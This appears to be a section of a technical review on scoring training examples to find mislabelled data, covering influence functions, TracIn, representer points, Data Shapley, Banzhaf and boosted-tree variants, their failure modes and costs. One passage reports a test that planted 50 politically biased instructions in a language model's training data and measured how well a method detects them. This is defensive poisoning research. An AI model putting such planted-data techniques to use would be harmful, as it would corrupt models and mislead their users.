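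High scores are easy to get on Click because its classes are imbalanced. In the replication, about 478 of its 500 rows (95.5%) are positive. Flipping 20% of all labels turns about 96 positives into negatives and about 4 negatives into positives, so 96 of the 114 rows then labelled negative are mislabelled. A reviewer who inspected all the rows labelled negative first would find 96% of the flipped labels there, and the area under the precision–recall curve would be about 0.8. This rule would roughly match the class-wise score on Click and beat Data Shapley's score with logistic regression, without using a model.

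Semmler and de Benito Delgado also examined the idea behind the class-wise version, which is that some rows raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on their own class. Such rows were fairly common in four of the nine datasets, including CPU and Diabetes. But their frequency did not clearly correlate with how much the class-wise version improved on other methods.

Two other variants did poorly in the replication. Data Banzhaf was weak at finding corrupted labels, although it was the best at identifying the most useful rows. Beta Shapley with α = 16 did much worse than Data Shapley, the reverse of what Kwon and Zou reported. In the OpenDataVal tests, α = 4 often worked better than 16, so the best weighting seems to vary between experiments.

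Sampling error may explain some of these disagreements. For both Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, the set of highest-valued rows varied across the 20 runs, even though the data split and the model's training were the same each time. The replication measured this only for the highest-valued rows, and the lowest-valued ones, which a reviewer would inspect first, might be more stable.

### Adapting the methods to decision trees

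For tabular data, people often use gradient-boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression because they usually predict better. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of questions, such as whether a customer's income exceeds some threshold, until each row reaches a leaf. All rows in a leaf receive the same value. Boosting starts with a constant prediction and adds trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the errors that remain. The final prediction for a row is the constant plus the sum of the values of the leaves it reaches in all the trees.

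Influence functions need parameters that vary smoothly with the weight of each training row. In gradient-boosted decision trees, the leaf values do, but the splits don't. As a row's weight changes, a split stays the same until another fits better, and then every later tree may change too. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, therefore use methods that assume removing a row may change the leaf values but not the splits.

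To show what this assumption does in the four-point example, we fit one tree with a single split, using squared loss, no penalty and a learning rate of 1. The initial prediction is the average label, −0.5. The best split separates the two negative inputs from the two positive ones. The tree then lowers the prediction for the negative inputs to −1 and raises the prediction for the positive inputs to 0, the average of their two labels.

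| Input | Recorded label | Prediction | Training loss | Validation loss without the point, same split | BoostIn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The average validation loss with all four points is 0.25. Training loss cannot distinguish the flipped point at 2 from the correct one at 1, because they share a leaf and pull its value equally in opposite directions. The validation points make it possible to tell them apart, because without the flipped point the leaf predicts 1 and the validation loss falls to zero.

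If we remove the correct point at −2 and fully retrain, the old split and a split between 1 and 2 fit the remaining points equally well. If the algorithm chooses the new split, the prediction at −1 changes from −1 to 0 and the validation loss doubles to 0.5. Under the fixed-tree assumption, removing this point has no effect.

Brophy and his co-authors tested a counterpart of each of the three methods. LeafInfluence, which Sharchilev and colleagues proposed in 2018, corresponds to influence functions. It calculates how each leaf value would change if a training row had slightly more weight. A change in an early tree alters the errors that later trees correct, so the full calculation must follow this effect through all the trees. A simplified version, LeafInfSP, follows it only for the reweighted row.

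*TREX* corresponds to representer points. It gives each row one feature per leaf, equal to one divided by the number of training rows in that leaf if the row reaches it and zero otherwise. Two rows that share a small leaf are therefore treated as more similar than two that share a large one. TREX fits a linear substitute model with a squared penalty to these features. As in a neural network's final layer, the prediction for a row is a sum over the training rows of each one's weight times its similarity to that row. TREX subtracts one training row's term from this sum and records how much the loss on the predicted row changes.

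This benchmark uses *SubSample* in place of Data Shapley. *SubSample* is the same Feldman and Zhang estimate that represents influence functions in the OpenDataVal benchmark, computed here with 4,000 models that each trained on 70% of the rows. Brophy and colleagues describe it as a simplified Data Shapley because it averages contributions at one subset size instead of all sizes. It is a poor substitute, since using only 70% subsets leaves out the small subsets where a flipped label usually does the most harm.

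The study also introduces *BoostIn*, an adaptation of TracIn that treats the model after each new tree as a checkpoint. A training row z can affect another row z′ through a tree only if both reach the same leaf. The score adds up these effects:

BoostIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ℓ′ₜ(z′) · η · (gₜ + hₜθₜ)/(Hₜ + λ),

where the sum covers only the trees in which z and z′ share a leaf. Here ℓ′ₜ(z′) is the derivative of the loss on z′ with respect to its prediction after tree t, and η is the learning rate. For the training row z, gₜ and hₜ are the first and second derivatives of its loss with respect to its prediction before that tree. The leaf has value θₜ, Hₜ is the sum of the second derivatives of all its training rows, and λ is a penalty.

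For the flipped point and the validation point (1, +1), ℓ′ = −1, g = 0.5, h = 1, θ = 0.5 and H = 2. The score is −1 × (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = −0.5. A negative score means the training point raises the loss, so the flipped point ranks as the most harmful. The two points with negative inputs do not affect the validation loss, because the prediction for their leaf is exactly right.

### Flipped labels with boosted trees

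Brophy and colleagues used 22 tabular datasets, with between 768 and 250,000 rows, and four implementations of boosted trees: LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and the one in scikit-learn. Thirteen datasets have two classes, one has seven, and the other eight have numeric labels, such as the strength of a concrete sample. The researchers corrupted 40% of the training labels in each dataset. For numeric labels, they substituted a random number between the lowest and highest values in the data.

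Brophy and colleagues used a tenth of the test rows as a validation set. For each method, they summed each training row's influence on the validation losses and inspected the most harmful rows first. For comparison, they also inspected the training rows in order of training loss, starting with the highest. After inspecting 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the training data, they ranked the methods by the number of corrupted labels found, then averaged the ranks over inspection depths, implementations and datasets.

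BoostIn and LeafInfSP had the best average ranks, slightly ahead of training loss, though all three found similar numbers of corrupted labels. The full LeafInfluence, TREX and SubSample, the direct counterparts of influence functions, representer point selection and Data Shapley, did worse than BoostIn and LeafInfSP. LeafInfluence was too slow for nine of the datasets, so the main comparison covers the 13 smaller ones. The results on all 22 datasets, without LeafInfluence, were similar. The paper shows the counts and ranks only in charts.

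Training loss did well for a method that used no validation labels. BoostIn and LeafInfSP did use them, which may partly explain their small advantage. Brophy and colleagues also calculated BoostIn's self-influence, which needs no validation labels, but reported only how it affected the model after correction, not how many wrong labels it found.

The design also makes it hard for any method to stand out. With 40% of labels corrupted, even a perfect ranking can contain only 2.5 times as many corrupted labels as a random order at these depths. At a noise rate of 5%, it could contain up to 20 times as many in the first 5% of the ranking. Also, 6 of the 13 smaller datasets have numerical labels, so a corrupted label can fall close to the original by chance. Missing such a label would hardly matter, but it counts the same as missing any other.

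The methods ranked differently when Brophy and colleagues corrected labels and retrained. BoostIn and LeafInfSP did best on test loss, but TREX and TreeSim tended to do better on accuracy. TreeSim is a simpler score that multiplies the leaf similarity of two rows by +1 if their labels match and by −1 if they do not. Its success is a little surprising because it does not use the model's errors.

Leave-one-out did poorly across the study's experiments, even though it measures the effect of each removal exactly. When the task was to find training rows that support a particular prediction, the row it ranked first had the largest effect. But removing its top two rows together changed the prediction's loss less, on average, than removing only the first. Removing even one row changed which training and test rows shared leaves, as in the four-point example. The resulting jumps are real effects of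 a single removal, but they do not add up across removals. A method that ignores them can therefore estimate leave-one-out less accurately and still rank rows more usefully.

### Self-influence, validation influence and anomalous rows

Training loss and self-influence need no validation labels, but the boosted-tree test compared only training loss with validation influence. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared self-influence with three scores that use a validation set. They computed all four with TracIn from the final layer of neural networks, so differences between the scores do not come from different ways of estimating influence. The three validation scores work as follows:

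- Marginal influence is the sum of a row's influences on all validation examples.
- Average absolute influence ignores the signs before averaging, so helpful and harmful effects cannot cancel out.
- GD-class adds up influence separately by class and takes the smallest total.

Myrtakis and colleagues sampled a tenth of each of three tabular datasets, Jannis, Forest Cover and Epsilon, and used 80% of each sample for training. On these they trained a transformer, a residual network and a simpler feed-forward network from scratch. For images, they fine-tuned three pretrained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the main test, they changed 10% of the labels, repeated each experiment five times and calculated F1 with the cut-off at the true noise rate.

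Self-influence was best at finding uniformly flipped labels in both tabular and image data. It did worse when the errors affected only one class, especially in the networks trained from scratch. This matches the CIFAR-100 test, where pair flips were harder to find than uniform ones.

Its F1 also fell at lower noise rates, within a tested range of 1% to 30%. Some of this fall comes from the change in noise rate itself, so a lower F1 does not necessarily mean that the ranking got worse. With the cut-off at the true noise rate, a random ranking has an expected F1 of 0.01 when 1% of labels are wrong and 0.30 when 30% are.

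Marginal influence performed worst. Myrtakis and colleagues attribute this to cancellation between positive and negative influences, but the sorting direction may also have contributed. They define positive influence as helping a prediction but treat the highest scores as the most suspicious. Taken literally, this puts the most helpful training rows first in the inspection order. Average absolute influence avoids this problem but does not distinguish very helpful rows from very harmful ones. The poor results are therefore weak evidence against validation influence sorted in the right direction.

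Self-influence from the final layer resembles training loss, but the study did not include a ranking by training loss, so we cannot tell whether self-influence would also have beaten that simple method.

Myrtakis and colleagues also tested whether the scores find unusual inputs, which they created in the tabular data by removing most rows of one class. Self-influence and average absolute influence found the remaining rows of that class in Epsilon, which has two classes, but F1 was close to zero in Jannis and Forest Cover, which have more than two. The transformer classified almost none of the rare rows correctly in any of the three datasets. In Jannis, self-influence from the first epoch alone found all the rare rows, so summing the scores over all of training had hidden an early signal.

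Such rows have correct labels, so a score used only to find wrong labels should ideally not flag them, but Epsilon shows that self-influence can. KNN-Shapley has a similar tendency. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the measurements and left the labels alone, KNN-Shapley found the altered rows with an average F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.39 for Data-OOB and 0.29 for random scores. Most other methods were close to random.

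On images, none of the four influence scores reliably found corrupted pictures or groups of pictures from another dataset. The second failure matters for label checking because pictures from another dataset can also be mislabelled. For example, Myrtakis and colleagues added Fashion-MNIST clothing to the handwritten digits and labelled it with a digit class. ResNet-20 learned to assign the clothing to that class with 100% accuracy, which would leave little error for a score to detect by the end of training.

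### What each study compared

Scores from different studies are not comparable. At a noise rate of 20%, a random order has an F1 score of 0.29 with the k-means cut-off but about 0.2 with the cut-off at the true noise rate. The table therefore lists which methods did better or worse within each study. The dataset counts include only tabular datasets.

| Study | Datasets and model | Wrong labels | Measure | Did best | Did worse | Training loss tested |
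|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 6, logistic regression | 5–20% | F1, k-means cut-off | Data-OOB, followed by KNN-Shapley, Data Shapley, Beta Shapley and DVRL | Leave-one-out, subset estimate, Data Banzhaf, AME | No |
| *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* | 10, mainly nearest neighbours | 5% | F1, true noise rate as cut-off | Soft-label KNN-Shapley, "influence function" of unclear type | Leave-one-out, Beta Shapley, hard-label scores | No |
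| Schoch and colleagues | 5, logistic regression and SVM | 20% shuffled | Area under precision–recall curve | Class-wise Shapley, usually followed by Data Shapley | Leave-one-out | No |
| Semmler and de Benito Delgado | 5, logistic regression | 20% | Area under precision–recall curve | Data Shapley on most datasets, class-wise Shapley on two | Beta Shapley, Data Banzhaf | No |
| Brophy and colleagues | 22, boosted trees | 40% | Average rank after inspecting 5–30% | BoostIn and LeafInfSP, with training loss close behind | LeafInfluence, TREX, SubSample, leave-one-out | Yes |
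| Myrtakis and colleagues | 3, neural networks | 1–30% | F1, true noise rate as cut-off | Self-influence from TracIn | Three validation-influence scores from TracIn | No |

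## How the rankings go wrong and how to check them

A score that finds wrong labels in one study can fail in another, often because of problems that users can test for on their own data. Some of these problems affect only one method, and others affect all three.

### Influence estimates that disagree with retraining

Influence functions rely on the curvature of the loss at one point, but in a deep network that curvature can change quickly as the parameters move, and the loss can have many minima. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how well the estimates predict changes in a test example's loss. They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the existing parameters and calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes.

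The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, for which the exact Hessian could be computed. The correlation was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay (a squared penalty on the parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations. On MNIST, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50.

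Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for the VGG13 network was 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without it. For the small MNIST network, the correlation also varied from 0.38 to 0.92 between test images. It was much higher for the most influential training images than for those with low scores, which is reassuring for label checking because a reviewer reads only the top of the list.

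On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining was also unreliable there. Two more epochs of training on the complete data changed one test image's loss by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training images.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They blame the earlier result on a lack of repetition and statistical tests. But they scored and retrained only the final layer. With the earlier layers fixed, that is a convex problem at any depth, so their test may have avoided the difficulty. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that the estimates were much less accurate in larger networks. They also question rank correlation as a measure, because it was about 0.85 in two cases, even though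 the estimates matched the actual changes apart from scale in one and clearly did not in the other.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trace the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining to five sources. Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from the one near the current parameters. Damping keeps the estimate close to the current parameters. If the original training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. The other two sources are the linear approximation and the error in solving for the inverse Hessian. In every network they tested, the first three sources accounted for most of the disagreement.

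They conclude that the usual estimate approximates a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For an example z and current parameters θ̂, this is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ̂)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²,

with ε = 1/n for removal. The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions f on the training inputs. For squared loss, D is half the squared difference between the new and current predictions. The second term removes z's contribution to the loss, and the third is the damping.

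Suppose training on the four-point example stops at θ = 0.05, halfway to the minimum at 0.1. Retraining to the minimum without the correctly labelled point at 1 gives 0.053, so the point appears to have almost no effect. But training on all four points to the minimum would have given 0.1, so removing the point lowers θ by 0.047. The influence formula, applied at θ = 0.05, estimates a fall of 0.0475, and the PBRF, with the penalty treated as damping, gives 0.05. The influence estimate is therefore more useful here than comparing the retrained model with the one that stopped early.

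For networks trained on MNIST, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence estimates and each kind of reference value. With only 20 examples, correlations below about 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
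| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Later work has often adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same damped estimate, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its scores against the PBRF instead of retraining. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still says that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a response. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers a different justification by showing that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run step by step, even when the loss is not convex.

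Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can replace retraining when the aim is to find mislabelled examples. A ranking that agrees poorly with retraining may therefore still be useful. Since agreement with the PBRF doesn't prove that a ranking finds wrong labels, a more direct check is to flip some labels that people have already verified, then compare the share of flips the ranking finds with the share found using training loss. Planted flips are often easier to find than real errors, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

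### Test examples that no training example influences

Yeh and colleagues computed influence functions for 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images. For over 300 of them, every training image had an influence of exactly zero. For roughly 200 more, the largest influence was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸. The influence formula multiplies by the gradient of the test loss, which is nearly zero when the model is very confident and correct. 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, which probably explains the exact zeros. Representer values use the network's activations instead of the test loss, so they did not vanish.

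Validation images that the model classifies correctly with high confidence have loss gradients near zero, so they contribute little or nothing to a ranking by influence on validation loss. The ranking then depends on the few images that the model finds difficult. This is easy to miss because the average gradient over the whole validation set is rarely zero. Counting the validation images with near-zero gradients can reveal the problem, as can recomputing the ranking without the ten images that have the largest gradients. If the top of the list changes greatly, it depended mainly on those ten. Measuring influence on the logit or the margin instead of the loss lets confidently classified images contribute to the ranking. Higher numerical precision removes exact zeros but still leaves those images with almost no weight.

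### Rankings that change with the random seed

Two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, so an example that matters in one may not matter in the other. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images of 0 and 1, and on about 800 images of the handwritten letters A and B from the CoMNIST dataset. They varied the initial parameters, the data order or the batch size, and measured how much the scores changed.

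Influence functions and leave-one-out values were the least stable. When only the initial parameters differed, the rank correlation between two runs on MNIST was 0.01 for influence functions and 0.04 for leave-one-out, compared with 0.83 for TracIn and 0.91 for representer points. Karthikeyan and Søgaard used the exact inverse Hessian, so the instability did not come from a stochastic solver. But they noticed that small changes in damping changed the influence scores a lot.

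The proposed remedy is to average each example's score over several training runs. The table shows the overlap between the highest-scoring tenths of the training set for two single models, and for two averages of 20 models each. The top tenths of two random rankings would overlap by 10%.

| Method | MNIST, single models | MNIST, averages | CoMNIST, single models | CoMNIST, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
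| Leave-one-out | 17% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 29% | 29% | 25% | 27% |
| TracIn | 62% | 82% | 61% | 83% |
| Representer points | 68% | 93% | 62% | 83% |

Averaging scores across models made TracIn and representer points much more stable but did not make influence functions any more stable. A few models with a nearly singular Hessian may produce extreme scores that dominate the average. Averaging each example's rank instead of its score would limit their effect.

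These numbers measure influence on individual test images, so they may not apply to self-influence. The networks were also almost perfectly accurate, so their gradients were small and influence functions had little to measure. A ranking that is stable across seeds can still be wrong. The original representer ranking is nearly the same for all test images with the same predicted class, which probably explains some of its stability.

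Reviewers can check how much a ranking depends on the random seed by training the model twice with different seeds and comparing as many of the top-ranked examples as they plan to inspect. If they have time for 500 examples and only 150 appear in both top-500 lists, most of the first list depends on the seed.

An average can also hide differences in how examples affect individual runs. *f-INE* gives the case of one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1% and another whose removal raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so both have the same average effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues likewise found training examples that hardly changed the average prediction but greatly changed how much predictions varied between runs.

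The *f-INE* method compares two sets of gradient products from one training run, one from batches that include the example and the other from batches that do not. The easier it is to tell the two sets apart, the higher the example's score. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, the training data contained 50 planted instructions biased against a politician. The first 20% of the *f-INE* ranking contained more than 60% of them, compared with 44% for a version of TracIn adapted to language models. The *f-INE* scores also varied less across three seeds. But the planted instructions were not wrong labels, and on flipped MNIST labels the method's lead over TracIn was negligible.

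### Noise in the Data Shapley utility

If retraining on the same subset changes accuracy by one percentage point, this noise can be larger than the contributions Data Shapley averages. In *Data Banzhaf* (2022), Wang and Jia valued 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in training randomness. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Data Shapley. The values of the mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those of the others.

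Wang and Jia propose the Banzhaf value instead:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where the sum covers every subset S without example i. Each subset counts equally, whereas Data Shapley gives equal weight to each subset size. Since most subsets contain about half of the examples, those sizes dominate. In the four-point example, the flipped point's eight contributions add up to −3.5, so its value is −0.4375. The values of the correct points are 0.4375 at −2 and 0.1875 at both −1 and 1.

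Their argument for stability considers two examples whose average contributions differ by at least τ at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest total change in the utilities, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, that could make the two swap places. For leave-one-out it is τ, because changing one or two utilities is enough. For Data Shapley it is

τ(n − 1) / √(Σₖ 1/C(n−2, k−1)),

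with k running from 1 to n − 1. For the Banzhaf value it is τ · 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest possible for any value that meets the Shapley conditions other than efficiency. With 20 examples, the three margins are τ, about 13τ and 512τ. Data Shapley is more vulnerable because it gives a lot of weight to the few very small and very large subsets, where a small amount of noise can do the most damage.

The advantage is smaller than it looks from these numbers. If each of the 2ⁿ utilities has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the total noise is about σ · 2^(n/2), which grows as fast as the Banzhaf margin. The theorem also assumes a difference of τ at every subset size, but flipped and correct examples are often indistinguishable in large subsets.

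In the test on 20 images, the Banzhaf rankings were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.856 between runs. The results for finding wrong labels were mixed. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets, trained neural networks and flagged the lowest-valued tenth of the examples. Data Banzhaf had the highest F1 on six datasets, Data Shapley on three, a version of Beta Shapley on three and leave-one-out on one. The average F1 over the 13 datasets was 0.33 for Data Banzhaf and 0.35 for Data Shapley, although Wang and Jia describe Data Banzhaf as the best overall. On the three image datasets, Data Banzhaf found only 16% to 22% of the flipped labels, compared with the 10% expected from flagging examples at random.

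The difference makes sense if the Banzhaf value reduces noise but gives less weight to the small subsets in which a wrong label does the most harm. Data Banzhaf also did poorly in the OpenDataVal benchmark and in the replication by Semmler and de Benito Delgado.

The choice of utility can change the ranking even without training noise. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) varied parts of the utility, such as how to score models trained on very small subsets. Depending on the dataset and the part varied, 2% to 5% of the examples moved in or out of the lowest tenth. The Banzhaf value was much more stable than Data Shapley when the treatment of small subsets changed, but about as unstable under the other changes tested.

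To check whether noise is a problem, one can train several times on each of a few subsets and compare the spread in accuracy with the typical contribution of an example. Averaging the utility over repeated runs reduces the noise, and using a deterministic model, such as logistic regression or the nearest-neighbour classifier in KNN-Shapley, avoids it. Fixing the seed makes the ranking reproducible, but the ranking still depends on which seed was chosen.

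### Validation sets that are small, mislabelled or unrepresentative

A small validation set may contain nothing similar to a mislabelled training example. That example's score under Data Shapley or influence on validation loss is then close to zero. Averaging over more subsets or seeds does not help, because every run uses the same validation examples. One can check for this by splitting the validation set in half and comparing the rankings computed from each half. This needs no additional training, because one can calculate the utility for both halves from each model's saved predictions.

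Random errors in the validation labels do less harm than one might expect. Suppose there are two classes, a share ρ of the validation labels is wrong at random, and a model's true accuracy is a. Its expected measured accuracy is

(1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a.

If a fraction ρ of the validation labels is wrong, every Data Shapley value is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, and the expected order stays the same. With 10% errors, the values shrink by a fifth, so noise is larger relative to them. With 50% errors, they all become zero, as in the four-point example when one of the two validation labels is wrong.

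Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones. If the same annotators labelled the training and validation sets and confused vipers with sidewinders in both, a mislabelled training image helps the model reproduce the mistake on the validation set. The image then gets a good score, while a correctly labelled one may look harmful. Splitting the validation set does not reveal the problem, because both halves contain the mistake. Someone with better information can check for it by relabelling a random part of the validation set. Self-influence does not use the validation set, but it cannot reliably expose a systematic error either, since the model may have learned the error as a pattern.

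If the validation data come from a different population than the training data, the score measures how useful an example is for the validation population. The Nottingham health centre's negative value, which Ghorbani and Zou attribute to its unusual patients, may be a case of this. A mixed validation set can also hide differences between examples. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* points out that validation accuracy averages over classes and subpopulations, and constructs a small case where every training example gets the same value. To check for a mismatch, one can compare how common each class and known subgroup is in the training and validation sets, or train a classifier to tell their inputs apart. If the classifier succeeds easily, the sets differ. One can then score each subgroup against validation examples from the same subgroup.

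### Models that memorise or fail to learn

All three methods depend on a model that has learned the general pattern but not the individual wrong labels. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, the example's loss, representer weight and self-influence are all close to zero. Data Shapley does not use the example's own loss, but it can also fail, because a flexible network can fit an isolated wrong label without changing any validation prediction. The example's contribution is then near zero.

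The model's accuracy on its own training labels can show memorisation. If a random check suggests that 10% of the labels are wrong and the model agrees with 99% of all recorded labels, it has fitted at least nine tenths of the wrong ones. Using earlier checkpoints can help, as it did for TracIn. For a ranking by loss, another option is to split the data into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four.

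If a model has learned nothing, the scores computed from it mainly reflect which class it favours. This probably happened to Mercier and colleagues at a noise rate of 50%. Before computing any scores, one should compare the model's accuracy on trusted labels with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

### Very high noise rates

A ranking based on the recorded labels depends on most of them being correct. With K equally common classes and uniform flips, the correct label remains the most common within each true class while the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. With pair flips, the limit is 50% for any number of classes.

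In the four-point example, flipping the label at −2 as well as the one at 2 changes the fitted slope from 0.1 to −0.1, which has the wrong sign. The validation labels are still correct.

| Input | Label | Training loss | Self-influence | Influence on validation loss | Data Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Flipped | 0.32 | 0.512 | 0.352 | −0.458 |
| −1 | Correct | 0.605 | 0.242 | −0.242 | 0.208 |
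| 1 | Correct | 0.605 | 0.242 | −0.242 | 0.208 |
| 2 | Flipped | 0.32 | 0.512 | 0.352 | −0.458 |

Training loss and the size of the representer weight now both rank the correctly labelled points first. Self-influence still finds the flipped points, but only because they lie farthest from zero. The two scores that use trusted validation labels work as intended.

The training data alone cannot show that the majority of labels are wrong. Checking a random sample of labels gives an estimate of the noise rate. If 20 of 100 checked labels are wrong, the estimate is 20%, with a standard error of four percentage points. If the rate is close to the limit, a small set of trusted labels will probably help more than a better scoring method.

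### Errors concentrated in one class

A low overall noise rate can hide a class with mostly wrong labels. If 60% of the examples in one of ten equal-sized classes have the same wrong label, only 6% of the whole dataset is mislabelled, yet the model will learn the wrong label for that class. The correctly labelled examples in that class will then have the highest loss.

Similar errors can also mask one another. Karthikeyan and Søgaard point out that when two similar examples support the same part of a decision boundary, removing either one changes little, but removing both moves the boundary. Leave-one-out values and influence functions measure the effect of one removal at a time, so both examples can get small scores. Data Shapley is less affected because many of the subsets it uses contain only one of the two.

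Karthikeyan and Søgaard also tested the methods on a concentrated error. They added a small visual mark to 100 training images of the digit 0, relabelled them as 1, and scored influence on test images of 0 with the same mark. With scores averaged over 20 models, influence functions, representer points and TracIn all identified the altered images. In the same test on CoMNIST letters, TracIn succeeded but the other two failed. A user looking for an unknown error would not have test images with the mark.

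Checking a random sample from each class, as well as from the whole dataset, can reveal such errors. A table comparing the recorded classes with the predictions of a model trained on other data can also help if most disagreements involve one pair of classes. It will not help if the wrong label has become the majority. Once a suspicious group is known, one can remove all of it, retrain several times and measure the effect on trusted examples of that class. Basu and colleagues also recommend testing groups of examples in very large datasets, where the effect of a single example is too small to measure.

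### Rare examples with correct labels

A rare example can have a high loss because the model was trained on too few like it. Its self-influence can also be high, as Myrtakis and colleagues found for a rare class, and its Data Shapley value may be low if the validation set contains nothing similar.

A list dominated by one unusual subgroup, such as night-time photographs or patients from one hospital, is a warning sign that the ranking may be picking out rare examples rather than errors. Influence on validation loss can help separate the two, as it did for the correct point at −2 in the original four-point example, but only if the validation set includes some examples of the same kind. If it doesn't, the nearest training examples in a pretrained network's feature space can help instead. Neighbours with a different label suggest an error, while a lack of close neighbours suggests a rare example,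 whose label someone has to check directly.

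## Cost, choice of method and what to do with flagged examples

Some scores can be computed with a single pass over the data, while others require thousands or millions of training runs. The table lists what each method requires for n training examples.

| Method | Access to the model | Trusted validation labels | Training runs or linear solves | Extra memory | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
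| Training loss | Predictions | No | None | One number per example | The model has not memorised the wrong labels |
| Representer weights | Final-layer features and outputs | No | One fit of the final layer | A feature vector per example | Squared penalty, stationary point |
| TracIn self-influence | Gradients at checkpoints | No | None, but one gradient pass per checkpoint | Saved checkpoints | Some checkpoints predate memorisation |
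| Self-influence | Gradients and Hessian products | No | n solves | A few vectors as long as the parameter list | Training reached a minimum, and removal is a small change |
| Influence on validation loss | Gradients and Hessian products | Yes | One solve | A few vectors as long as the parameter list | As for self-influence, and the validation set covers the relevant inputs |
| Leave-one-out | Training procedure | Yes | n runs | One model at a time | One removal has a larger effect than training noise |
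| Data Shapley | Training procedure | Yes | Up to n runs per random order | One model at a time | The utility is informative and not too noisy |
| KNN-Shapley | None, only input features | Yes | None, but one sort per validation example | A feature vector per example | Near neighbours usually share a class |

### A budget for 1,000 and 100,000 examples

Suppose a small model trains on 1,000 examples in 10 seconds, and one Hessian solve takes 1 second. A larger model trains on 100,000 examples in an hour, and one Hessian solve or one pass over the data takes a minute. Both have 1,000 validation examples, and training time is proportional to the number of training examples.

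| Score | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Under 1 second | 1 minute |
| Representer weights | About 1 second | About 2 minutes |
| KNN-Shapley | About 1 second | About 2 minutes |
| Influence on validation loss | About 2 seconds | About 5 minutes |
| Held-out loss, five folds | 40 seconds | 4 hours |
| Self-influence | 17 minutes | 69 days |
| Leave-one-out | 2.8 hours | 11 years |
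| Data Shapley, 200 orders, stopping after a tenth of each | 2.8 hours | 11 years |
| Data Shapley, 200 full orders | 12 days | 1,100 years |

KNN-Shapley stays fast because, as *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) explains, it spends most of its running time sorting, which takes about N log N steps per validation example. For the larger dataset, this comes to 1.7 billion steps in total, which take seconds to minutes on an ordinary computer. Self-influence, leave-one-out and Data Shapley can run on many machines at once. With 100 machines, self-influence for the larger dataset would take 17 hours and leave-one-out would take six weeks.

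The reviewer's time should be counted along with the computing time. At 30 seconds per example, checking all 1,000 examples takes a little over eight hours, so a small dataset may not need a ranking. Checking a tenth of the larger dataset takes 83 hours. If a better score places the same errors in the first 8% of the ranking instead of the first 10%, the reviewer saves 17 hours, which could justify an afternoon of computing but not 69 days.

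### Measured running times

Yeh and colleagues measured how long it takes to score all the training images for one test image, averaged over 50 test images. On CIFAR-10, influence functions took 267 seconds, with a standard deviation of 248 seconds. Representer values took 0.10 seconds, after a single 7-second fit. On Animals with Attributes, influence functions took 173 seconds and representer values took 0.19 seconds, after a 12-second fit for the representer method.

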